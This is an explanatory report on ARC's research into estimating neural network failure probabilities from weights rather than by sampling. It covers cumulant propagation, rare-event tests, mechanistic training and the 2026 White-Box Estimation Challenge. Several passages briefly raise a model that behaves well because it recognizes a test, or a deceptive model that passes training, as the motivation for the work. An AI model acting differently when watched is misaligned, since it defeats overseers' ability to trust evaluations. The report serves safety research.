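ARC had been looking for an estimator that behaved reasonably, but it had no benchmark for when a method was good enough. In 2025 it began looking for one that could do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Researchers can check this by experiment or by proof, for one type of network at a time. ARC calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle.

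The first version has four ingredients:

- a network M with weights θ, where M can include the catastrophe detector, so that its average output is the failure probability
- advice π, an explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the list of weights
- a tolerance ε, which sets the computing budget at the cost of about 1/ε² runs of the network
- an estimator G, which reads the weights, the advice and the tolerance and returns an estimate.

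Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture says that for every type of network there is a G, and for every setting of the weights there is some advice, such that G's squared error is no larger than that. G must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. With ε = 0.01, for example, the budget is 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, and G must typically come within 0.005 of the true average.

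This version has a loophole, which ARC pointed out itself. The advice could simply state the answer, and G could copy it. To close the loophole, ARC split the input into a context c and the rest, x. The advice is fixed first, then c is chosen at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that particular c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, far too many to fit in advice the size of the network. ARC requires G to do well only on average over c, because some values of c could encode arbitrary programs, and no advice written beforehand could explain them all.

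A second revision addresses how to find the advice, since good advice is of little use if nobody can produce it. In the "train and explain" version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, sees the same random choices, and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

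By June 2026 ARC was also stating a more modest principle. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes an average-case version, in which a mechanistic estimator can match sampling over random instances of any type of network. Random networks have no special structure to explain, so the estimator needs no advice until it is applied to trained networks.

### Matching is too easy when failures are rare

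Sampling estimates rare failures so poorly that its error is easy to match. Suppose a model fails with probability 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million runs. The variance of a single run is about 10⁻⁹, so the principle allows a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, which is a thousand times smaller. It would keep passing until the budget reached about a billion runs, when sampling would begin to produce failures.

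For low probability estimation, ARC needs much more than the principle guarantees. ARC argues that the principle has to cover the worst cases, such as networks whose outputs are effectively random, where nothing can do much better than sampling. It expects an estimator that matches sampling in those cases to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. This is plausible, but it is a separate conjecture, and showing only that an estimator matches sampling does not support it.

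### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule covers a network's parts as well as its outputs. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated on other inputs.

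Suppose a network reads 10 bits, so it has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 of these inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would report 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it uses the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network does always output 1, the estimator can report that only once it is given advice that explains why.

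Refusing to generalize from samples would be perverse in ordinary statistics, but it makes more sense for a model that may be behaving well because it recognizes a test, since its behavior on test inputs is then a poor guide to its behavior on other inputs. The estimator may still use random numbers to choose which parts of a network to inspect, as long as it does not generalize from them.

The rule excludes QLD and GA-AMLS, which both rely on sampled activations, so their success on the 2024 benchmark is not evidence for the matching sampling principle.

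### Why ARC believes the principle

Sampling works on any network, because random inputs are representative. ARC thinks deduction can keep up because a surprising average must have a cause. For example, suppose a circuit that reads 100 bits should output 1 half the time, assuming independence, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to notice the difference, and with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap that large can't be luck.

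One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, as in the example with x₂, and advice can describe this reuse. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then lists those bits, and the estimator tries as many of the combinations as it has time for. If it can try only 512, it assumes the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest, and it still does slightly better than sampling.

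The belief behind this is the no-coincidence principle, a name ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. It holds that if a formally defined system does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a version for circuits. If a circuit always outputs 1, there should be an argument that makes this plausible, and for most circuits that don't always output 1, there should be no such argument. The second condition is needed because an estimator that accepted an argument for anything would be useless.

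The evidence for the principle comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues in *returning to arc* that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising computational result they have studied. Neural networks are the exception so far. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but they can't yet predict the rate by analyzing the model. Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. He puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%, and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Critics doubt that anyone can find the explanations for trained networks.

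ARC has also solved some cases. The first was estimating the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of k randomly chosen planes through the origin. This equals the chance that a random layer of k ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) outputs only zeros. If the planes were all at right angles, the k events would be independent and the chance would be 2⁻ᵏ. But random planes are never exactly at right angles, and each deviation creates a small correlation. For example, if the angle between two planes' normal vectors has a cosine of 0.1, the chance that the point lies on the positive side of both is 26.6% instead of 25%.

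ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and updates a polynomial that approximates the region satisfying all the conditions so far. A larger budget allows a higher-degree polynomial. In 100 dimensions, a budget of a million samples allows degree 3, because 100³ is a million. ARC extended the method to random logic formulas and to the permanents of random tables of +1s and −1s. It has also used cumulant propagation, which passes a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer, to match and beat sampling on wide random neural networks.

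These results all concern random objects, and none of them needed advice. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compared the random case to the first step of a proof by induction and expected extending it to trained networks to be much harder. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on one trained case, a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer is trained. The advice in that case is a set of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial.

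ARC's best guess is that advice for deeper networks should be a compressed description of the network, since any structure in a network should allow a shorter description. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm would reproduce the network, but only by repeating all the training. Useful advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Winer said that these ideas were half-baked and that ARC did not yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind.

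### Explanations for an algorithm to read

Most interpretability research aims to give people at least a partial understanding of a network. Anthropic's team, for example, long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). ARC wants a complete explanation in a formal language. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to process it.

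ARC thinks this is necessary because networks probably contain structure too complicated for anyone to follow. If people don't have to read the explanations, a computer can search for them the way training searches for weights.

While ARC pursues complete explanations, two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have turned to more modest goals. Lindsey reports that over the past year the Anthropic team shifted its focus toward work likely to help safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

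An unreadable explanation is hard to check for errors, and ARC does not require the estimator to check it either. Suppose a training process tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output was unusually high by chance. An explaining algorithm with access to the training run could report this but could not give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to rely on an unproven claim. Requiring verifiable advice would multiply the computation allowed by the number of weights. ARC argues that the "train and explain" version does not need verifiable advice, because it already requires accuracy on average over the randomness of training. That is a reasonable answer if nobody has tampered with the training process, but it is much less reassuring if someone chooses the random values deliberately, since accuracy on average still allows a few very bad estimates.

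### From an explanation to a probability

ARC illustrates the benefit with a case like the three-neuron example. A catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says about three million runs are then enough to estimate it, although each condition's rate would be based on only about one occurrence. A hundred million runs would measure each rate to within about 10%, and that is still ten billion times fewer runs than it would take, on average, to see one catastrophe.

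However, measuring the three rates by sampling breaks Winer's rule, so a fully mechanistic version would also have to deduce them from the weights.

In ARC's full plan, developers would monitor training, turn the structure that appears into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

They would still need to know what inputs the model will receive. Analyzing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help, and Matolcsi had objected that such facts can change an estimate enormously. Winer answers that developers may learn about the inputs by ordinary sampling, because users' questions, unlike the model's weights, have not gone through a training process that might have made them look harmless. For instance, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown center, a researcher can estimate the center from examples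 and deduce the rest. Winer concedes that this reasoning depends on nobody having poisoned the data, and that as of June 2026 ARC had spent very little time on real-world inputs.

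## Estimates read from the weights of random networks

ARC's most complete result so far avoids the problem of real-world inputs by using inputs that are easy to describe. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked on the 2024 benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded ARC's part of the work.

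The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of width n with L hidden layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its n inputs by an n × n table of weights and applies a ReLU to each result. One last multiplication by a table of weights gives the outputs. Every weight comes from a bell curve with variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training, and every input number comes from the standard bell curve. The goal is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs. If the last step gives only 1 or 0, that average is the probability of a 1.

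### One neuron by hand

The method is cumulant propagation, which goes through the network one layer at a time and updates a summary of how the layer's values are distributed. Take a single neuron whose input Z follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so half the outputs are exactly zero and the rest follow the right half of the bell curve. The mean output is

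E[max(Z, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The mean of the squared output is 0.5, half the mean of Z², because the output is zero when Z is negative. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. If the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, the mean output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. These values are exact, apart from rounding.

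The next weight matrix adds no error either, because the rules for the mean and variance of a weighted sum hold for any distribution. Suppose a neuron in the second layer takes 0.6 times the output of this neuron minus 0.8 times the output of another with the same mean and variance, and the two outputs have a covariance of 0.025. Its input then has a mean of (0.6 − 0.8) × 0.399 ≈ −0.080 and a variance of (0.36 + 0.64) × 0.341 − 2 × 0.48 × 0.025 ≈ 0.317.

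The error enters at the second ReLU. The formula for the mean output requires the input to follow a bell curve, but the second neuron's input is a combination of bell curves with their left halves cut off. The problem is worst for a neuron that depends on only one other. If its only input is the first neuron, with a weight of 1, that input is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is still 0.399. But a bell curve with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 has a quarter of its area below zero. The formula counts that quarter as zero and gives 0.485, about a fifth too high.

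The error is much smaller for a neuron with many inputs, because the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, whatever their individual distributions. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, is zero for a bell curve and about 1.64 for a single ReLU output. It is typically about 0.006 for a neuron that adds up 256 independent ReLU outputs using weights of ±1/16 with random signs.

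### A whole layer at a time

The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Multiply the means by the weight matrix W, and turn the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each result as a bell curve and calculate its mean and variance after the ReLU.
4. Multiply the covariance between each pair of neurons by the average slopes of their two ReLUs.
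5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then multiply the means by the last weight matrix and report them.

In step 4, a ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope is ½ when the input is centered on zero. If two standard inputs have a covariance of 0.1, this shortcut gives their outputs a covariance of ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258; the shortcut omits terms in the square and higher powers of the covariance.

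The shortcut is much worse for variances. A variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, and here it is 1 instead of 0.1, so the terms with higher powers are no longer small. The shortcut would give 0.25 for the variance of the ReLU output, but the true value is 0.341. Step 3 avoids this error by calculating the variance directly from the mean of the squares.

### Tracking the departures from a bell curve

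Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Cumulants of the third order and higher are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a layer's values depart from that shape. A third-order cumulant can describe the lopsidedness of one neuron's values or a relationship among three neurons.

Suppose A and B are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and C is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero. But all three are +1 one time in four, since C is +1 whenever A and B are, and this would happen only one time in eight if all three were independent. The third-order cumulant of A, B and C is 1, so an algorithm that tracks it can detect the dependence. This matters for failures like the one in Hilton's three-neuron example, which occur only when several conditions hold at once.

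Including third-order cumulants removes about 40% of the error even in the very unfavorable case worked out above. The first neuron's output has a third cumulant of about 0.326. The correction to the next estimate is a sixth of this, times a coefficient of −0.633 that depends on the ReLU and on the mean and variance of its input. It lowers the estimate from 0.485 to 0.450.

Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to order K and tested K from 1 to 4. At width 256, a table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion, though many entries are duplicates. A "factorized" version of the algorithm stores the largest table as a list of smaller pieces, which reduces computation by a factor of n. The list gets longer at every layer, so computation grows with the square of the depth.

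ARC had proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, and other researchers had published formulas for the version with means and covariances. According to Hilton, the algorithm's new details make its error small enough to compete with sampling. One extends the direct calculation of variances to higher orders. Another applies when K is odd, and adds a single number that summarizes the next order up. When K = 1, for example, the algorithm tracks the means and the average variance. When the researchers removed both details, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and sampling did better.

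### What the theorems guarantee

Sampling with N runs has a squared error proportional to 1/N, and each run takes about n² operations per layer. To reach a squared error of 1/nᴷ, sampling therefore needs about nᴷ runs and nᴷ⁺² operations. The table compares this with cumulant propagation, omitting constants that depend on K and depth.

| Highest order tracked (K) | Squared error | Sampling | Basic version | Factorized version |
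|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n³ | n² | n² |
| 2 | 1/n² | n⁴ | n³ | n³ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

For a general tolerance ε, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version needs no more than this, and that the factorized version needs only n/ε². The guaranteed gains are smaller than those in the table because K must be a whole number. A researcher who wants an error slightly below 1/n² must spend the time needed for K = 3, which gives more accuracy than necessary.

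The second theorem applies only if ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, that requires roughly the accuracy of 65,000 or more samples. Both theorems require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the network widens. They hold the number of layers constant, and the error is averaged over random weights, so it could be much larger for a particular network.

The proofs also cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs with more work. For now, the case for ReLU networks rests on experiments. Experiments would be necessary anyway, because the theorems don't determine how wide a network has to be before the method has an advantage.

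### Accuracy for the same computation

The researchers ran the algorithm on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five random draws of the weights for each setting. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. They compared the errors of cumulant propagation and sampling at the same number of FLOPs.

At width 256, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. Hilton reports that, with 4 layers, the best versions outperformed sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs for the same error. With 8 layers, the factorized versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results were similar for GELU and tanh networks.

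The method needs wide networks. In narrow ones, especially those with many layers, it did poorly, and tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. Depth is a problem because each layer passes its approximation errors to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error for a network with L layers of width n is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this when L is large. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the squared error by eight, unless the width also doubled. The error from sampling does not grow with depth. A public contest in 2026 tested deeper networks.

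FLOP counts also make the method look faster than it currently is. The tables of cumulants are symmetric, so an ideal program would calculate each distinct entry once. The researchers' program also calculated the duplicates, but they left those operations out of the count. They counted only about 7/18 of the operations for multiplying a full third-order table by the weights, and about 5/32 for a fourth-order table. Correcting for this would hardly affect a thousandfold gain but could remove much of a tenfold one.

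When run on hardware, the method was still faster than sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but Hilton says it was often slower overall. Most of the running time went to a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in ordinary Python instead of optimized code. They expect better programming to bring the running time closer to the FLOP count. This is plausible, since nobody had seriously tried to optimize the code, but so far the hundredfold saving applies only to the number of arithmetic operations.

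### Rare events

To test estimation of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. Because the weights were random, some neurons crossed the threshold fairly often and others almost never did.

The result applies to one kind of network, with width 256 and three ReLU layers followed by the threshold. The researchers used the factorized version with K = 3, which took about as many FLOPs as N = 5,695 sampled runs. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the probabilities into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten. For probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, 100 times lower than 1/N, the error was under 30%.

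With 5,695 runs, naive sampling would have about a 1% chance of producing such an event, and its typical error would be around 1,000%. By the formula from the first section, it would need about 6.3 million runs, or 1,100 times as many, to reduce the error to 30%. So the advantage over naive sampling was much larger for rare events than for ordinary averages in networks of similar size.

The 30% is a root mean square over the probabilities in a range, so we can't tell from it how many individual estimates were that close. The method's accuracy also declined as the events became rarer. It beat the other methods down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. For the rarest events, no method did significantly better than always answering zero. The "sometimes" in Hilton's summary is therefore important. A one-in-a-billion failure would have been too rare to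 estimate at this budget.

The researchers compared the method with four others:

- naive sampling
- sampling the mean and variance of the number that feeds the threshold, then assuming a bell curve, much as GLD does
- sampling the third cumulant as well, and using it to correct the bell curve
- always answering zero

For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by the corrected bell curve, the plain bell curve, always estimating zero, and naive sampling. Using cumulant propagation only for the mean and variance did about as well as the plain bell curve, so most of the plain curve's error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

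The third cumulant, which measures skewness, has a large effect on tail probabilities. If a neuron's values follow an exact bell curve, the probability of exceeding a threshold 4.5 standard deviations above the mean is 3.4 in a million. A skewness of only 0.05, which would be hard to see on a graph, raises this to about 6 in a million. Measuring the skewness from 5,695 samples has a typical error of about 0.03, enough to shift the estimate by half of the bell-curve value. Calculating the skewness from the weights avoids this sampling error.

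This is good evidence that a calculation from the weights can estimate the tail of a random network better than a curve fitted to samples. A similar layer-by-layer calculation failed on the 2024 benchmark, but activations stay much closer to a bell curve when the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve.

The comparison left out importance sampling, which had beaten extrapolation in 2024. It would probably compete well here, because the number that has to exceed 3 varies smoothly with the input, so gradients lead toward the rare event. A random network is very unlikely to contain the hidden branch that worries safety researchers, since it has not been trained to have one.

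### Training on the estimate

Each step of cumulant propagation is differentiable, so a developer can train a network by gradient descent on the estimate itself. ARC calls this mechanistic training.

Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. The goal was to minimize the average squared difference between their outputs. Ordinary training estimates that difference by running both networks on a batch of inputs.

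Mechanistic distillation runs neither of them. The researchers combined the teacher and the student into a single network that receives the same input twice, then used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the means, variances and covariances of the outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the average squared difference is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

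If the means are 0.5 and 0.4, the variances 0.23 and 0.20, and the covariance 0.15, the loss is 0.01 + 0.23 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.14. Training can reduce it by matching the means or by making the two outputs rise and fall together.

The researchers trained one student by mechanistic distillation and another by ordinary gradient descent, for 256 steps each. Ordinary gradient descent used 36 inputs per step, which took about as many FLOPs as mechanistic distillation. Both students learned to copy some of the teacher's behavior, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient.

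Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a student stops being random as it trains. The second is that sampled estimates are noisy but right on average, so their errors partly cancel over many steps. A mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, in which case the errors add up.

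The main benefit of training on mechanistic estimates would be in handling rare events, not in matching ordinary training on common behavior. If a dangerous event never comes up in training, ordinary training does nothing to prevent it, while a good mechanistic estimate would include the event's expected loss at every step. Hilton expects the trained model to avoid the event better, though it may perform worse elsewhere, and hopes the same approach could catch a deceptive model during training even if it behaved well on every training input.

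The distillation experiment didn't test any of this, because its loss contained no rare event and its networks were tiny. It showed that gradient descent on the estimate can work, which is a necessary first step.

Cumulant propagation would also need changes before it could handle the rest of training. It starts from bell curves and tracks the lowest-order departures from them, but in a trained network particular higher-order departures may matter much more. ARC hopes to identify those using advice collected during training.

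### Products of random conditions

The matching sampling principle covers far more than MLPs. Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold because it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. ARC has been testing the conjecture on simpler random problems.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) deals with functions that multiply many simple factors together:

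M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x).

If each factor is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the product is 1 only when all k conditions hold, and its average over x is the probability that they all hold. ARC's earlier problem with random planes is one example, and random 3-SAT is another. In 3-SAT, each condition is a clause such as "x₁ or x₅ or not x₈". A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times in eight, so it satisfies 155 random clauses about once in a billion tries on average.

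The third example is the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s. Suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means the worker can do the job. The permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. With 30 workers and each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random assignment works about once in a billion tries.

Like the algorithm for random planes, the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because an exact description would soon require an infeasible amount of computation. ARC calls such methods deduction–projection estimators. Cumulant propagation is one of them, because it computes the next layer's cumulants and then drops those that matter too little to justify the computation they require.

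Choosing what to keep is difficult. The estimator's description of the product so far only has to give the right average once the remaining factors are multiplied in. If those factors could involve only the first ten variables, for example, the estimator could safely discard information about how the others affect the result. In the random problems, the distribution of the remaining factors is known, though not how each will turn out. ARC uses the distribution to rank pieces of information by how much they are likely to affect the final answer, and keeps as many of the top ones as the budget allows.

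The resulting algorithms roughly match or beat sampling for random planes and random 3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors in compute. ARC is further from matching sampling for tables of 0s and 1s. In 2025 it listed tables of +1s and −1s as a solved case, but it now describes that case as trivial. The terms being averaged are uncorrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, so their average is extremely close to zero, and an estimator that always returns zero has a smaller squared error than any feasible amount of sampling.

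These problems are closer than the threshold test to failures that require many conditions to hold at once. But ARC still measures success against sampling, and when the event is rare enough, an estimator that always answers zero can meet that standard. Matching sampling on 30 random planes therefore doesn't establish that the estimate is within even a factor of ten of the truth. The rare-event test on MLPs is better evidence on this point because it measured relative error.

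The methods for products also depend on symmetry. Random planes have no preferred direction, so the estimator can determine in advance which information will matter. As of late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had worked out, apart from some details, how to handle planes that favor a single direction in a particular way. It had no general solution for uneven distributions and no solution for planes chosen by a learning algorithm.

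## The 2026 public contest on white-box estimation

Hilton reported in May 2026 that ARC's method for random networks worked best on wide, shallow ones and lost its advantage as they got deeper. A month later, ARC offered prize money to anyone who could do better. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes essentially the same problem as ARC's own paper, with a fixed limit on compute. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions.

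Contestants could use any method, including running the network on sampled inputs. ARC wrote that it ultimately wanted whichever algorithm performed best, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. A contest can show which approaches people get furthest with in a few months, but it can't refute a claim about the best possible algorithm, because someone may find a better one after it ends.

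### The task and the score

Each entry was a program that took a network's weights and estimated every neuron's average activation over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only the estimates for the last layer were scored, because scoring every layer would have combined many separate problems into one, the organizers explained in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). AIcrowd computed the reference answers by sampling, with about 15,000 times the compute available to an entry, according to its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

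| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | July 31, 2026 | October 17, 2026 |
| Width and hidden layers | 256 by 32 | 1,024 by 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| FLOP budget per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | $10,000 | $20,000 |

One run of the Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million FLOPs, because each of its 32 layers needs 256² multiplications and about as many additions. The budget was enough for about 65,000 runs, and so was the Phase 2 budget for the Phase 2 network.

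An entry's score was its squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and lower scores were better. For example, an entry with a squared error of 4 × 10⁻⁷ that used half its budget scored 2 × 10⁻⁷. According to AIcrowd's *scoring model*, the multiplier could not go below 0.1, so an entry that used 1% of the budget got the same multiplier as one that used 10%. If an entry went over the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaced its estimates with zeros.

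Under this rule, a plain sampler couldn't improve its score by changing the number of runs. Halving the runs doubles the squared error and halves the multiplier, so the score stays the same until the multiplier reaches its minimum. To do better, an entrant had to get more accuracy from each operation.

AIcrowd graded every Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, but neither set determined the prizes. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant, marius_binner, asked whether contestants could tune their programs to the public networks, and the organizers replied that they would rank the finalists on newly generated networks.

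The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the prizes for algorithmic ideas itself. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it asked for mechanistic methods and expressed less interest in ones that depended on heavy sampling, tuned constants or careful performance optimization. A clever sampling method could still win if it relied on an interesting fact about the networks' structure. These preferences did not affect entrants' scores.

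### Sampling led in Phase 1

The organizers wrote in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 had tended to be variations of sampling. They gave no figures, so the numbers below come from participants' write-ups, and nearly all refer to the public networks.

The write-ups are a biased sample, because entrants could lose a prize by publishing a good method. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that one entrant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that beat his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

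With the whole budget, plain random sampling had a squared error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of about 0.0008. The activations have a typical size of about 1, so random sampling was already accurate to about a tenth of a percent. The entrant skye_nygaard (2026) replaced the random inputs with carefully chosen ones and reduced the squared error to 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ with 64% of the budget. That gave a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than plain sampling.

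### Why chosen inputs beat random ones

The method of chosen inputs relies on the fact that these ReLU networks have no added constants, so multiplying every number in the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. The output for any input is therefore the input's length times the output for an input of length 1 in the same direction. The average length of a random input is known exactly (it is about 16 for 256 numbers), so only the average over directions has to be estimated. Random sampling wastes some of its runs on measuring the effect of length, and it also chooses the directions at random.

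A single ReLU neuron with two inputs shows why random sampling is inefficient. Its input directions form a circle, and its output at angle θ is cos θ where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. The true average is 1/π, or about 0.318. Averaging the output over eight random directions gives a typical error of 0.136, because several often land on the same side of the circle. If the eight directions are instead spaced 45° apart, the estimate is always between 0.302 and 0.327, however the set is rotated, so the error never exceeds 0.017.

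There is no simple way to space points evenly in 256 dimensions, so several teams used a known, very regular arrangement of directions. It has 129 sets of 256 lines. The lines within a set are at right angles to one another, and each line gives two opposite directions, for a total of 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. Lines from different sets always meet at the same angle, about 86.4°. Angles between random lines vary, so some random directions end up too close together and others too far apart.

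Team Puffi, one of the higher-ranked teams that published, compared several arrangements of inputs on the same networks. Random inputs had 2.36 times the squared error of 128 of these sets, and scrambled Sobol points, a standard way to spread points evenly, had 1.39 times. The figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update to the survey by a security engineer who also entered the contest.

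The advantage is much smaller than in the example with two inputs. The 66,048 directions give the exact average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less. But a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends, and after 32 layers it has too many bends for any low-degree polynomial to fit closely.

The regular arrangement also reduces computation, because most of the sets have a structure that lets a program use additions and subtractions instead of multiplying the first layer by the directions. Entrants saved more computation by skipping neurons that were almost always zero. These savings let skye_nygaard run about as many inputs as the whole budget would normally allow while using only 64% of it.

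One entrant, kaileh57, proved that for very wide networks with 32 layers, no fixed set of 66,048 directions with fixed positive weights can have an average squared error more than about 0.02% lower than this arrangement's. Further progress would require adapting the estimate to the particular network.

Two teams found that weighting the 129 sets unequally could remove most of the error if they chose the weights using the true answers. The error was still about five times lower on neurons they hadn't used to choose the weights. But neither team found a way to choose good weights without knowing the answers. The highest public score remaining at the end of Phase 1 was also about five times better than the published methods using these directions, and its author had published nothing about it. That author may have solved the weighting problem, though the similar improvement could be a coincidence.

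### Why formulas fell behind at 32 layers

The simplest analytic entry was the version of ARC's method that tracks means and covariances, which AIcrowd gave contestants as an example. An entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, gives this method's Phase 1 score as 6.62 × 10⁻⁶, ten times worse than plain sampling.

Covariance propagation and random sampling were about equally accurate at equal compute. At width 256, covariance propagation takes about as many FLOPs as 512 random runs, less than 1% of the budget, and jamesrahenry found a median error ratio of 1.04 between the two at that compute. Sampling can use the rest of the budget, and 127 times as many runs make its squared error 127 times smaller. Repeating covariance propagation doesn't reduce its error, because it gives the same answer each time. The contest's discount for using less compute was capped at a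 factor of ten.

Tracking higher-order cumulants, the obvious way to use more compute on the formulas, hardly helped at this depth. The entrant hyojun_kwon found that the gain from ARC's third-order version shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and that the fourth-order version ran out of memory. The entrant also found that errors in the means neither die out nor grow as they pass through the layers, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

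The organizers also said at the town hall that as a random network gets deeper, its neurons' values depend more and more on a few shared directions. This probably hurts cumulant propagation, which works best when a neuron's inputs are nearly independent. ARC was looking into using more compute on the few directions that matter most.

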